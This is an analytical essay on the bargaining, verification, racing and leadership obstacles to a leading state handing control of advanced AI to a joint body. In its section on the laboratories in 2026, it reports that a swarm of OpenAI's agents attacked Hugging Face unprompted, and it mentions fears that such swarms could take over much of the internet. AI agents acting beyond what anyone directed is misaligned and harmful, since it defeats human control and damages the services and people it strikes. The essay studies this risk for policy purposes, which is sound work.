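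It may be too late for the United States and China to agree in this way, because American officials already speak openly of keeping their lead. Laboratories within one country may be less sure which of them will finish first. They could agree now on the terms under which the winner will hand control to a joint project. Their government could enforce the contract if it acted before the winner became too powerful to coerce.

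## Disagreement over how decisive the lead is

Even if a court could enforce every promise, a leading state and its rivals might fail to agree because they expect different things to happen without a deal. Suppose the leader would end up with 90 out of 100 if its lead proves decisive and 50 if it doesn't, and the laggard would get the rest. An agreement would avoid the waste of a race and raise the total to 110. If the leader thinks there is an 80% chance that its lead is decisive, its no-deal value is

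0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82.

The laggard puts the chance at only 20%. It expects the leader to get 58 without a deal, so it demands 42 for itself. Together they demand 124, but only 110 is available.

If they agreed on either estimate, they could make a deal. At 80%, the leader would need 82 and the laggard 18, and at 20%, they would need 58 and 42, so either way 10 would be left to share. In general, if the leader's estimate is *a* and the laggard's is *b*, the leader needs 50 + 40*a* and the laggard needs 50 − 40*b*. These add up to 100 + 40(*a* − *b*), which exceeds the 110 available whenever the leader's estimate is more than 25 percentage points above the laggard's.

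The 25 points come from dividing the gain from agreement (10) by the difference that a decisive lead would make (40). If the agreement raised the total to 120, the estimates could be 50 points apart. An agreement that prevents a disaster can therefore survive much more disagreement than one that only saves some duplicated research. A deal is easier when the leader thinks a decisive lead is less likely than the laggard does. If the leader puts the chance at 20% and the laggard puts it at 80%, they would demand only 76 between them.

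### What a lead could be worth

Specialists disagree by more than 25 points on many questions that bear on this one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, published in September 2025, Miles Brundage predicted that AI would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Karl Mueller didn't expect AGI before the 2030s. Arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe guessed the early to mid-2030s, and Sarah Kreps thought it was 15 to 30 years away. They define AGI differently, which explains some of the spread. But they could all read the same public evidence, whereas the American and Chinese governments also keep secrets from each other.

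Forethought has argued that one country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. Under ordinary growth of 3% a year, a country that is a year ahead of another on the same path always has an economy 3% larger. But if AI systems and robots can build more of themselves, growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger, and the same one-year lead then produces a growing percentage gap.

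Whether a one-year lead is decisive depends on how long growth keeps accelerating before energy, land and materials run short, and nobody has any direct evidence about that. Suppose the leading country's output is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date in years and *T* is the date at which output would become infinite. A second country follows the same curve one year later. The leader's output is then 1 + 1/(*T* − *t*) times the follower's. Ten years before *T* it is 1.1 times as large, one year before it is twice as large, and about five weeks before it is 11 times as large, or 92% of the two countries' combined output. No real economy could follow this curve all the way to *T*, because shortages would slow its growth first.

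In his chapter in the Kreps collection, Fearon disputes that a huge economy would give a country control over its rivals. He points out that North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the larger and stronger side could expect to win. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can prevail if it cares more about the outcome.

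He doubts that AI could end this situation through a perfect missile defence. A state whose missiles no longer worked could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in Foreign Affairs in 2025, also doubt that AI will free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation.

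Conquest is unlikely for these reasons, but a laggard can lose a great deal without being conquered. A nuclear-armed state with 2% of world output might keep its territory and still have little influence over trade, technology or the use of space. A leader thinking about wealth may call its lead decisive, while the laggard's generals, thinking about invasion, may deny it, even if both sides make the same forecasts.

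The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the much slower work of building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to reorganise production around it. Fearon makes a similar point about armies. An AI system might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, train the troops and settle thousands of disputes about how to use it. If adoption is this slow, a laggard has time to respond to a breakthrough. The argument is weaker if AI systems can do much of the work of adoption themselves, for example by running new factories with few human workers to retrain.

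A lead may also be short because rivals copy the leader. Vaynman and Volpe expect no substantial delay between one major power's breakthroughs in AI and another's. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export controls. Brundage warns that leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated states from stealing their work, so other countries would be close behind by default and limited mainly by their computing power. But a country that steals a model and has a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies, which could leave it far behind if the copies are doing research.

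### How far behind the followers are

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. These figures count against claims that the United States was years ahead in released models or that China had caught up.

They don't reveal whether the lead is decisive, for several reasons:

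- Outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use. Brundage recalls that companies sometimes kept finished models for many months before releasing them. If one laboratory holds its best model back for six months and another releases at once, a comparison of public models can be wrong by half a year.
- Tests have a ceiling. When two models both answer nearly every question correctly, their scores are close even if one could solve much harder problems. A follower that trains its models on similar questions can also look closer than it is.
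- A test score measures one copy of a model at work. It leaves out how many copies a country can run and whether its armed forces and companies can use them.

The significance of a one-month lead may also change. If AI research sped up tenfold, the leader would make as much progress in seven months as it used to make in almost six years. A rival that had always been seven months behind could miss the danger because the gap in months had not changed. But if progress slowed or reached a limit, a seven-month lead might soon matter very little. Each government can interpret the public figures to suit its own forecast.

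### Why the leader cannot simply prove its lead

The leader knows more about its secret models than its rivals do, so it could try to settle the disagreement by sharing what it knows. But it has reasons both to exaggerate its lead and to understate it. A stronger position earns better terms in a handoff, and Mueller notes that AI companies have strong incentives to oversell their technology to attract investment. But a rival that believes the exaggeration may attack before it is too late, so Mueller advises a leader with an insecure rival not to oversell what AGI would do. A laggard can't tell which motive is behind a given statement, so it learns little from what the leader says.

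A demonstration would be more convincing than a statement, but it might endanger the lead. The rival would want to know whether the results were genuine, whether the model had seen the answers in training, and how much computing power it had used. The answers could help the rival copy the model or identify which data centres to attack. As Patell and Guest point out, a rival's doubts can help keep the peace, so a convincing demonstration could also remove one of the leader's protections.

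Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyse this dilemma for weapons. They ask why states rarely agree to limit arms, although arming wastes money that both sides could share. They argue that fear of secret cheating is at most part of the answer, because a state can usually prove that it isn't arming by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war.

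In their model one state could arm secretly and another monitors it. A secret programme costs *u* in each period and has a chance *f* of succeeding. If it succeeds, the state gains *G* compared with having no deal. Monitors detect an unfinished programme with probability *w*. The deal saves the two sides *S* between them, and the monitoring state can offer up to that amount as a reward for good behaviour. The first state loses the reward if the monitors catch it or if the programme succeeds and becomes visible. With *d* again as the value today of a benefit in the next period, it complies if

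*d*[*f* + *w*(1 − *f*)]*S* ≥ *d* × *f* × *G* − *u*.

If *d* = 0.9, *S* = 6, *G* = 30 and *u* = 0.5, monitors need at least a 34% probability of detecting a secret programme that has a 10% chance of success in each period, and at least 88% if that chance is 20%. Technology that can advance suddenly therefore requires far more intrusive inspections.

Inspections can also reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build its own weapons than to keep the deal. If inspectors could reach 88% only by seeing things that would tempt their government to attack, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this side effect, a deal is always possible in their model, however tempting it is to cheat.

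Their historical cases include Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so the lack of direct evidence did little to persuade them that it had stopped. The United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count without needing permission.

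A leader's refusal to let others inspect its AI systems is hard to interpret, because it might be protecting the technology behind a large lead from theft or hiding that its lead is small.

How intrusive inspections must be depends on what the parties want to learn. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Producing the material requires a few large and recognisable plants, while assembling a weapon takes little space and resembles work on ordinary explosives. In AI, data centres are like the plants, and new training methods are more like the assembly work. Inspectors could probably count a rival's chips without learning its best ideas, but to judge whether its lead was decisive, they would also have to know how well it used those chips.

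Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one would not work for the most capable AI models. Nuclear inspectors learned little about a country's conventional forces, whereas AI inspectors might need to see algorithms and training data that a country also uses in its economy and its army. Brundage is more hopeful, because he thinks special hardware could confirm certain facts about an AI system while keeping the rest private, and that governments could account for most of the world's advanced chips. Even if he is right, the hardware couldn't show how much power the systems a rival has built will bring in five years.

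Secrecy can lead to an attack as well as a failed negotiation. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study power shifts that a state causes by investing in its military. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, their threat to attack deters it. If they can't, the state may be tempted to finish arming before they find out. Knowing this, rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. A laboratory that kept a harmless research programme secret could expose its country to such an attack.

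Uncertainty can also reduce the danger of war. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a study of how states estimate future shifts in power, finds that the usual models predict too many wars because they leave out the uncertainty in those estimates. A state that isn't sure its rival will become stronger has less reason to attack now. The two findings are compatible, because a state can be reassured when it doubts how much a rival's known programme will achieve and still be alarmed when it can't tell whether the rival has a secret one.

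### Whether two optimists can fail to agree

The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that a crisis is more likely to turn into a war if the two countries disagree about which is stronger. Political scientists call this explanation mutual optimism, since each side expects to do well by fighting. Similarly, the leader and laggard at the start of this section each expect to do well without a deal.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object that sensible parties should learn from each other's confidence. Suppose both governments initially give the lead a 50% chance of being decisive. The leader then sees secret test results that multiply the odds by four, raising its estimate to 80%. The laggard learns something about its own progress that divides the odds by four, lowering its estimate to 20%. If the two pieces of evidence were independent and the governments pooled them, both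 estimates would return to 50%. The leader would then demand 70 and the laggard 30, so they would reach a deal.

The two sides may not even need to show each other the evidence. When the leader sees the laggard turn down a reasonable offer, it should consider what the laggard might know, and the laggard should do the same when the leader turns one down. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism can't cause war if three conditions hold: everyone knows that war is wasteful, war happens only if both sides prefer it to a settlement, and both sides recognise that they are about to fight.

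The second condition doesn't fit a handoff, because the leader can refuse one by itself. In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) find that when either side can choose to fight, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. So the objection shows that an observer can't predict a breakdown just by finding that both sides are confident, not that private information is harmless.

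In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reply that the theory needs a mechanism linking beliefs to war, and that existing models supply two. One is costly signalling, in which a party takes a risk or bears a loss to prove that it is strong. The other is the trade-off between making a generous offer and making a smaller one that the other side may reject.

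A leader's private information about its lead can prevent a handoff deal. Suppose the leader's secret results tell it whether its chance of a decisive lead is 80% or 20%, while the laggards know only that it is one of the two. They can offer the leader 82, which it will accept in either case, and keep 28. Or they can offer 58, which it will accept only if its chance is 20%. They then keep 52 if it accepts and get 18 if it refuses. If they think the two cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 35 to them on average and the high offer only 28, so they make the low offer, and half the time there is no deal. They would make the high offer only if they thought the probability of the 80% case was above about 71%. A leader whose chance is 20% can't get the high offer by claiming 80%, because the laggards know it would gain 24 if they believed it.

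The deal in this example fails because the leader's information is private and its claims aren't credible, even though nobody is irrational or too optimistic. If independent evaluators could tell the laggards which case was true without revealing anything else, the parties would always agree.

Evaluators would help less with disagreements about how the world works. Fey and Ramsay assume that the parties start from the same beliefs and differ only because they have seen different evidence. Forethought disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about how quickly an economy can change, and neither side would be likely to give way just because the other is stubborn. Governments with such different views would be similarly unlikely to give way, so they might have to settle the matter with a kind of bet, perhaps enforced by a jointly controlled AI, or wait for events to prove one of them wrong.

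### Disagreement or distrust

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives two reasons to doubt that missing information is the main cause of long and serious conflicts. The first is that fighting should reveal this information, but some wars go on long after it has done so. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. Powell quotes Fearon's observation that after a few years of war, the two sides usually understand each other's abilities and determination quite well.

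Powell's second reason is that some states fight because they have learned more about each other. In the standard informational models, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always prefer to concede it, since conceding avoids the losses from war. Britain in the 1930s doesn't fit these models. It was unsure of Hitler's aims for years and kept making concessions, but it became less willing to concede as it grew surer of them. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell accepts that uncertainty played a large part earlier in the decade, and that Germany may have misjudged Britain in 1939. But he finds it much harder to use uncertainty to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940.

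More information could destroy a handoff agreement in a similar way. Suppose both sides put the chance of a decisive lead at 40%, so the leader demands at least 66 and the laggard at least 34. The leader could still enforce 70 after the transfer, so they can agree on that. Then both sides learn from a reliable test that the chance is really 80%, and the leader now needs at least 82. The laggard would promise 82, since that would leave it 28 and it expects only 18 without a deal. But the leader can still enforce only 70, so it refuses, even though both sides agree on the odds.

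Disagreement alone can also block a deal. In this section's first example, the leader and the laggard together demanded 124 out of 110, so even perfect enforcement wouldn't have helped. A negotiator would therefore need to find out which obstacle is present. If it is disagreement, better tests and shared forecasts should bring the two sides' demands closer together. If both sides accept the same evidence and the leader then asks for vetoes, deposits or custody of the chips, the leader is probably worried about whether the others will keep their promises.

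The commitment problem seems more basic than the problem of private information. Coe and Vaynman attribute much of the secrecy to it. They argue that a state refuses inspections because the inspecting side can't credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. If it could, the parties could share the private information that now causes them to disagree. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also gives commitment problems more weight than private information as a possible cause of war over AI, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

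Even so, disagreement may be the main obstacle to a deal early on, when governments know least about what AI can do. Powell similarly allows that uncertainty may explain why civil wars start, even if it can't explain why they last. A leader and its rivals could spend several years arguing about whether the lead matters. By the time they agreed that it did, the leader might need a larger share than it could enforce.

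## When the danger of the AI itself changes the leader's choice

A leading state that fears losing control of its own AI gives up less by handing it over than a state that thinks its systems are safe, so it may accept weaker promises in return.

In the running example, keeping control is worth 60 to the leading state if nothing goes wrong, and a handoff leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe. With the risk of keeping control at 20%, the leader had to be able to enforce about 50.5. Solving the same formula for the risk shows how frightened the leader must be before it accepts less. If it can enforce a share *s*, it prefers a handoff once the risk of keeping control exceeds

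1 − 0.95 × *s*/60.

| Enforceable share | Risk above which the leader prefers a handoff |
|---|---|
| 15 | 76.25% |
| 30 | 52.5% |
| 45 | 28.75% |
| 60 | 5% |

Using a commitment device to raise the enforceable share from 30 to 45 favors the handoff as much as raising the leader's estimate of the danger by almost 24 percentage points. Commitment devices and shared fear can therefore partly substitute for each other, but a leader that could enforce nothing would give up control only if it were certain of catastrophe.

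These thresholds assume that a catastrophe is no worse for the leader than losing everything to the receiving body, and people disagree about that. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If the leader counts a catastrophe as −100 instead of 0, the threshold at a share of 30 falls from 52.5% to about 23%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, worry about the opposite attitude. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Officials who thought a share of 30 was as bad as extinction would refuse the handoff no matter how dangerous their AI was.

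### A race that neither side wants

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. They accept two of its premises for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about their own survival. They then derive three dangers from these premises:

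- A rival that sees such an advantage coming has reason to attack before it arrives.
- The advantage is decisive only if AI improves too fast for others to respond, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it.
- Even if the winning state keeps control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country, and an American victory could end American democracy.

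A state that took these dangers seriously would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because 10 is better than 2. If the lone racer got 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

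With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. Inspections could therefore miss many violations and still support an agreement. Katzke and Futerman rely on inspections rather than penalties because they think no realistic penalty could outweigh a state's survival. In a trust dilemma, penalties are unnecessary as long as each side can see that the other is keeping its word.

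In their account, danger alone doesn't stop a country from building superintelligence. They imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds off, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, with results the United States considers equally bad. The United States then builds, even though it knows it is risking human extinction. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

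Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres and to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The second expectation is doubtful if superintelligence is developed from models that companies already sell.

### Racing towards an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability *π*. If it isn't safe, both players lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

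first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it doesn't affect which is better. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. For example, with a prize (*V*) of 50, a cost (*I*) of 10, an 80% chance of safety (*π*) and a loss (*D*) of 200 for each player in a catastrophe, the first player can expect −10 and the second −40. Each player would therefore rather go first, despite expecting a loss.

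Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which runs from 12.5 to 62.5 in the example. If each player instead loses 1,000 in the catastrophe, the upper end rises to 262.5, so a greater danger makes self-destructive racing possible over a wider range of prizes. Tan also doubts that voluntary pauses or a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster caused by AI, would stop the race, because neither changes what the winner gains.

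In the example, guaranteeing the runner-up about 44% of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy before the prize justified the risk to both players. But the winner would have to credibly commit to honoring this guarantee, as with any split agreed before the race is decided.

### What each model assumes about the rival

The two models differ mainly in what they assume about the rival. Tan analyses a race already under way and assumes the rival will keep racing, while Katzke and Futerman think the rival will hold back if it expects the other side to do so.

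This assumption matters more than any of the payoffs. Suppose Tan's players could also both hold back, which would be worth 0 to each. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first and can expect −25. A player who is sure what the rival will do should then do the same. If the rival races, racing gives −25 and holding back gives −40. If the rival holds back, holding back gives 0 and racing gives −10. So once both players can hold back, the suicide region is itself a trust dilemma.

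The size of the catastrophe then matters again. If each player would lose 200, a player should hold back when the rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. If each would lose 1,000, a chance of about 8% is enough. Greater danger makes restraint much easier if each side has some trust in the other, but has no effect if each is certain that the other will race.

Tan's assumption may not fit China. Rendall and colleagues find little sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, which doesn't look like consistent racing either. They warn that talk of a race could still start one if it convinced China that it had to compete.

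### What the laboratories did in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

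The laboratories did respond to the Hugging Face attack, although it was close to the kind of warning shot that Tan expected to change little. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would be longer if safety work was behind schedule, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to research more capable successors (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*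 (2026)).

This restraint is only weak evidence against the bleakest reading of Tan's model. Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic could therefore wait six weeks without expecting China to overtake it, and smaller-scale research continued. Tan allows for this, since a leader that knows its rival can't deploy soon risks little by being careful. A pause long enough to lose the lead would be much stronger evidence. The closest example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei said had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. But Mythos was a finished model, and holding it back didn't require Anthropic to stop developing others.

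Anthropic's pledges were closer to what Tan expected. In 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did. It also pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, describes this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. A company in a trust dilemma could make this promise sincerely, but a company that meant to race whatever happened could also make it without giving anything up. We therefore can't tell from the pledge which kind of company Anthropic is.

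Rivals also could do little to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can confirm the new one. The evaluators were supposed to help, but thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given them all the access employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between openness and security in arms control.

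Competition law is another obstacle, because a court could treat rivals' agreement to slow down as a cartel. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Its researchers feared that without common rules, careful companies would lose to reckless ones.

The laboratories' willingness to slow down is also poor evidence that governments are willing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei's own proposal gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion, since he wanted the United States to slow down without losing its lead and to keep advanced chips from China.

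### Pausing keeps control where it is

A company that pauses keeps its weights, chips and staff, and can start again at any time. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls even a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should set its own pace, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

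The law Amodei proposes would go further than his company's voluntary delay. The government could block a company from training or deploying a model that lacked adequate safeguards. Companies would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend the wait. A laboratory would still hold its weights, but a small part of its control would pass to the state, which would have some power over what the laboratory trained.

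The option to pause makes a full handoff harder to achieve, because a frightened leader can pause instead. Suppose that in the running example a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, but would let rivals catch up a little, reducing the value of control from 60 to 56. Pausing is then worth 0.9 × 56 = 50.4 to the leader, compared with 48 for carrying on. The leader would now prefer a handoff only if it could enforce about 53, instead of 50.5.

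A handoff is more attractive when a pause by the leader alone would leave most of the danger in place, for example because rivals would keep building. Even then, the leader would prefer a pause that also bound its rivals, if it could get one. Katzke and Futerman's argument supports a mutual pause better than it supports a handoff. A state that catches its rival cheating on a mutual pause can resume its own work, but a leader that has handed over everything no longer has that option if it catches the receiving body cheating.

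### Whether the receiving body would be safer

A handoff could make catastrophe more likely, although the running example has so far assumed the opposite. If a dangerous system had to be shut down within an hour, a board of many governments might take too long to decide. The leader's best engineers might refuse to move, leaving less experienced people in charge. Copying the weights to new sites would also give thieves more opportunities to steal them.

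If a handoff raised the risk from 20% to 25%, the leader would accept it only if it could enforce a share of at least 64, which is more than the 60 it gets by keeping control when nothing goes wrong. If the leader could enforce only 30, it would prefer a handoff with a 25% risk only if the risk of keeping control was above 62.5%.

Greater fear can make such a leader hold on to control. Tan describes a "saviour premium", the extra value a player sees in going first when it thinks its rival is less careful. The premium is the loss from a catastrophe (*D*) multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of safety. The same reasoning applies when a leader compares itself with a receiving body. Suppose the leader thinks its own systems have a 90% chance of being safe and the body's have only an 80% chance. If it would lose 200 in a catastrophe, keeping control is worth an extra 20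 to it. If it would lose 1,000, keeping control is worth an extra 100. Greater fear therefore favours a handoff only if the leader believes the receiving body would be more careful.

Leaders are not impartial judges of whether they are more responsible than their rivals. Tan observes that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, have each justified building advanced AI by arguing that others would do it less responsibly. They can't all be right, so an independent comparison of safety practices would be more informative than any leader's opinion of its own practices.

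The receiving body's design also affects how dangerous its slowness would be. Slow approval of new training runs would give safety researchers more time, but slow shutdowns could be disastrous. The body's members could require a broad vote to start a training run but let a small technical team stop one immediately. They could also leave the leader's engineers running the systems, which would preserve expertise and let the leader withhold it if the body broke its promises.

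## Why the people running the project may refuse what their state accepts

A few dozen people could decide whether a handoff succeeds, even after their government has agreed to it. They include the founders and executives of an AI company, its best researchers, the officials who work with the company and the head of government. A deal that makes their country richer and safer could still be bad for any of them.

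| Who | What they could lose | How they could obstruct a handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and large shareholders | Future gains on their equity, control of the company | Refuse to sell, sue the government |
| Chief executive | Position, fame, legal safety if the new owners examine old decisions | Delay, lobby, appeal to the public |
| Key researchers | Equity, influence over the technology, a mission they trust only themselves to carry out | Resign, withhold know-how |
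| Officials | Budgets, secret programmes, careers built on keeping the lead | Slow the paperwork, advise against the deal |
| Head of government | Popularity, office, in some countries liberty or life | Refuse to sign, or sign and then do nothing |

Money is the easiest of these losses to replace. But a researcher who believes that only her own team will build AI safely sees a handoff as a danger to everyone, so a larger salary won't change her mind.

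A head of government also has to worry about how a deal looks. Trager (2024) presents evidence in *A Preference for War* that a national leader's popularity is sometimes highest when the two sides split a disputed good equally. In the first example of a bargaining range, the weaker state could expect 20 from war and might be offered 30. Accepting 30 would be good for the country, but its head of government could still lose support for signing such a lopsided deal. Trager also finds that bellicose talk by foreign leaders makes a compromise look like an imposition, so American boasts about winning the AI race may make it harder for a rival government to sign.

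### When the decision-maker's stakes differ from the country's

In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) measure how far a decision-maker's incentives differ from the country's. They define political bias as the decision-maker's share of the gains from a war divided by the decision-maker's share of what the country puts at risk. At a bias of 1, the decision-maker weighs gains and losses as the country does. A general who would gain power from a victory has a bias above 1, and a politician who would lose office after a defeat may have one below 1.

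In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War destroys 10% of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's. Each country can expect to gain 0.5 × 40 = 20 and to lose 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, so neither should want to fight. But a decision-maker with bias *B* counts the gains *B* times over and prefers war if

20*B* > 30,

which means any bias above 1.5.

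A payment can sometimes prevent the war. If one decision-maker has a bias of 3 and the other is unbiased (a bias of 1), the unbiased side will pay up to 10 to avoid fighting, which is exactly enough to satisfy the biased one. If both have a bias of 3, no payment will work. Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased countries can always find a payment that avoids war, as long as the recipient can commit to peace. Without that commitment, even unbiased countries may fight.

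Share options can give an AI executive a bias of this kind. The executive gains as the company's value rises, but loses nothing more once it falls below the level at which the options pay out. If an all-out race would either make the company enormously valuable or end in an expensive failure, the executive would share fully in the gains, while investors and the public would bear most of the losses. A risk of human extinction counteracts this bias, since the executive would die too.

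A country may even benefit from having a biased person in charge. In the example, an unbiased citizen does better with a negotiator whose bias is 3, because that negotiator extracts 10 from an unbiased opponent. The risk is that circumstances change after the negotiator is chosen. If the winner of a war could take 60% of the loser's wealth instead of 40%, the same negotiator would hold out for about 17, the other side would still pay only 10, and the countries would fight. Similarly, a government might send a stubborn founder to negotiate better terms with a receiving body, then find that the founder won't accept any terms.

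The model has one pivotal decision-maker in each country. An AI project may have several people who can each stop a deal, which makes agreement harder than in the model.

### What rulers fear after losing office

Some rulers have more to fear than losing power. Goemans (2008) collected data in *Which Way Out?* on how rulers left office and what happened to them next. About 8% of those who left by the normal rules of their country suffered exile, jail or death. Of those removed irregularly, typically through a coup, 80% did. People who seize power have good reason to make sure their predecessor can't come back.

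To use invented figures, suppose a ruler loses 5 units of well-being by losing office, and another 50 if exiled, jailed or killed afterwards. If the risk of those punishments is 8% after an election defeat, the ruler's expected loss is 5 + 0.08 × 50 = 9. If the risk is 80% after a coup, the expected loss is 5 + 0.8 × 50 = 45. A ruler who expects a coup after an unpopular treaty would therefore need five times as much compensation as one who expects to lose an election.

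In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) uses the same idea to explain why some governments continue wars they are losing. He distinguishes democracies and dictatorships from mixed regimes, which combine some repression with some political competition. The rulers of mixed regimes are likely to lose power and face further punishment whether the defeat is moderate or disastrous. Since settling on moderately bad terms won't save them, they may as well fight on in the hope of victory. Goemans argues that this is why German and Russian leaders continued the First World War after they realised they were losing.

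A later study by the political scientist Prorok of civil wars between 1980 and 2010 supports this explanation. Leaders responsible for a war were less likely to end it or make concessions, and more likely to be punished if it went badly.

The theory fits American presidents and chief executives less well, because they usually leave office by the normal rules and keep their freedom and their money. It would apply to an executive who had concealed a serious accident, or an official who had run an illegal programme, because the receiving body would acquire the records. Prorok's finding suggests that one way round such people is to have the talks led by someone who had no part in the earlier decisions.

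### A deal that one person can block

Suppose a handoff would make the state 10 better off and a chief executive 5 worse off, and the executive can block it. If the state paid her 6, it would gain 4 overall and she would gain 1, so both should agree.

But they face the same deadlock as Acemoglu's dictator and his citizens. If she hands over control first, the state saves 6 by not paying, so she should agree only if she thinks the chance of being paid is above 5/6. If the state pays first, she gains 6 if she keeps control and only 1 if she hands it over.

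Paying the executive half in advance doesn't help. She keeps the first 3 whatever she does next, and the remaining 3 is less than the 5 she would lose by delivering. An advance payment affects her choice only if the state can recover it when she refuses.

Unlike Acemoglu's dictator, an American executive has access to independent courts. A bank could hold the 6 and release it when she delivers, and a judge could enforce the contract. This works well for money, as long as the government obeys its own courts, but badly for status and influence, because a judge can't make future officials listen to her advice or run the AI as she would have wished.

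When several people can each block a handoff, compensating them all may cost the state more than it would gain, even if the compensation is enforceable. If five researchers would each lose 3 and the handoff needs all of them, the state would have to pay more than 15 to gain 10. If any three of them could do the work, it would have to pay only a little over 9. The state would therefore gain a lot by finding out who is indispensable, and each researcher has a reason to appear indispensable.

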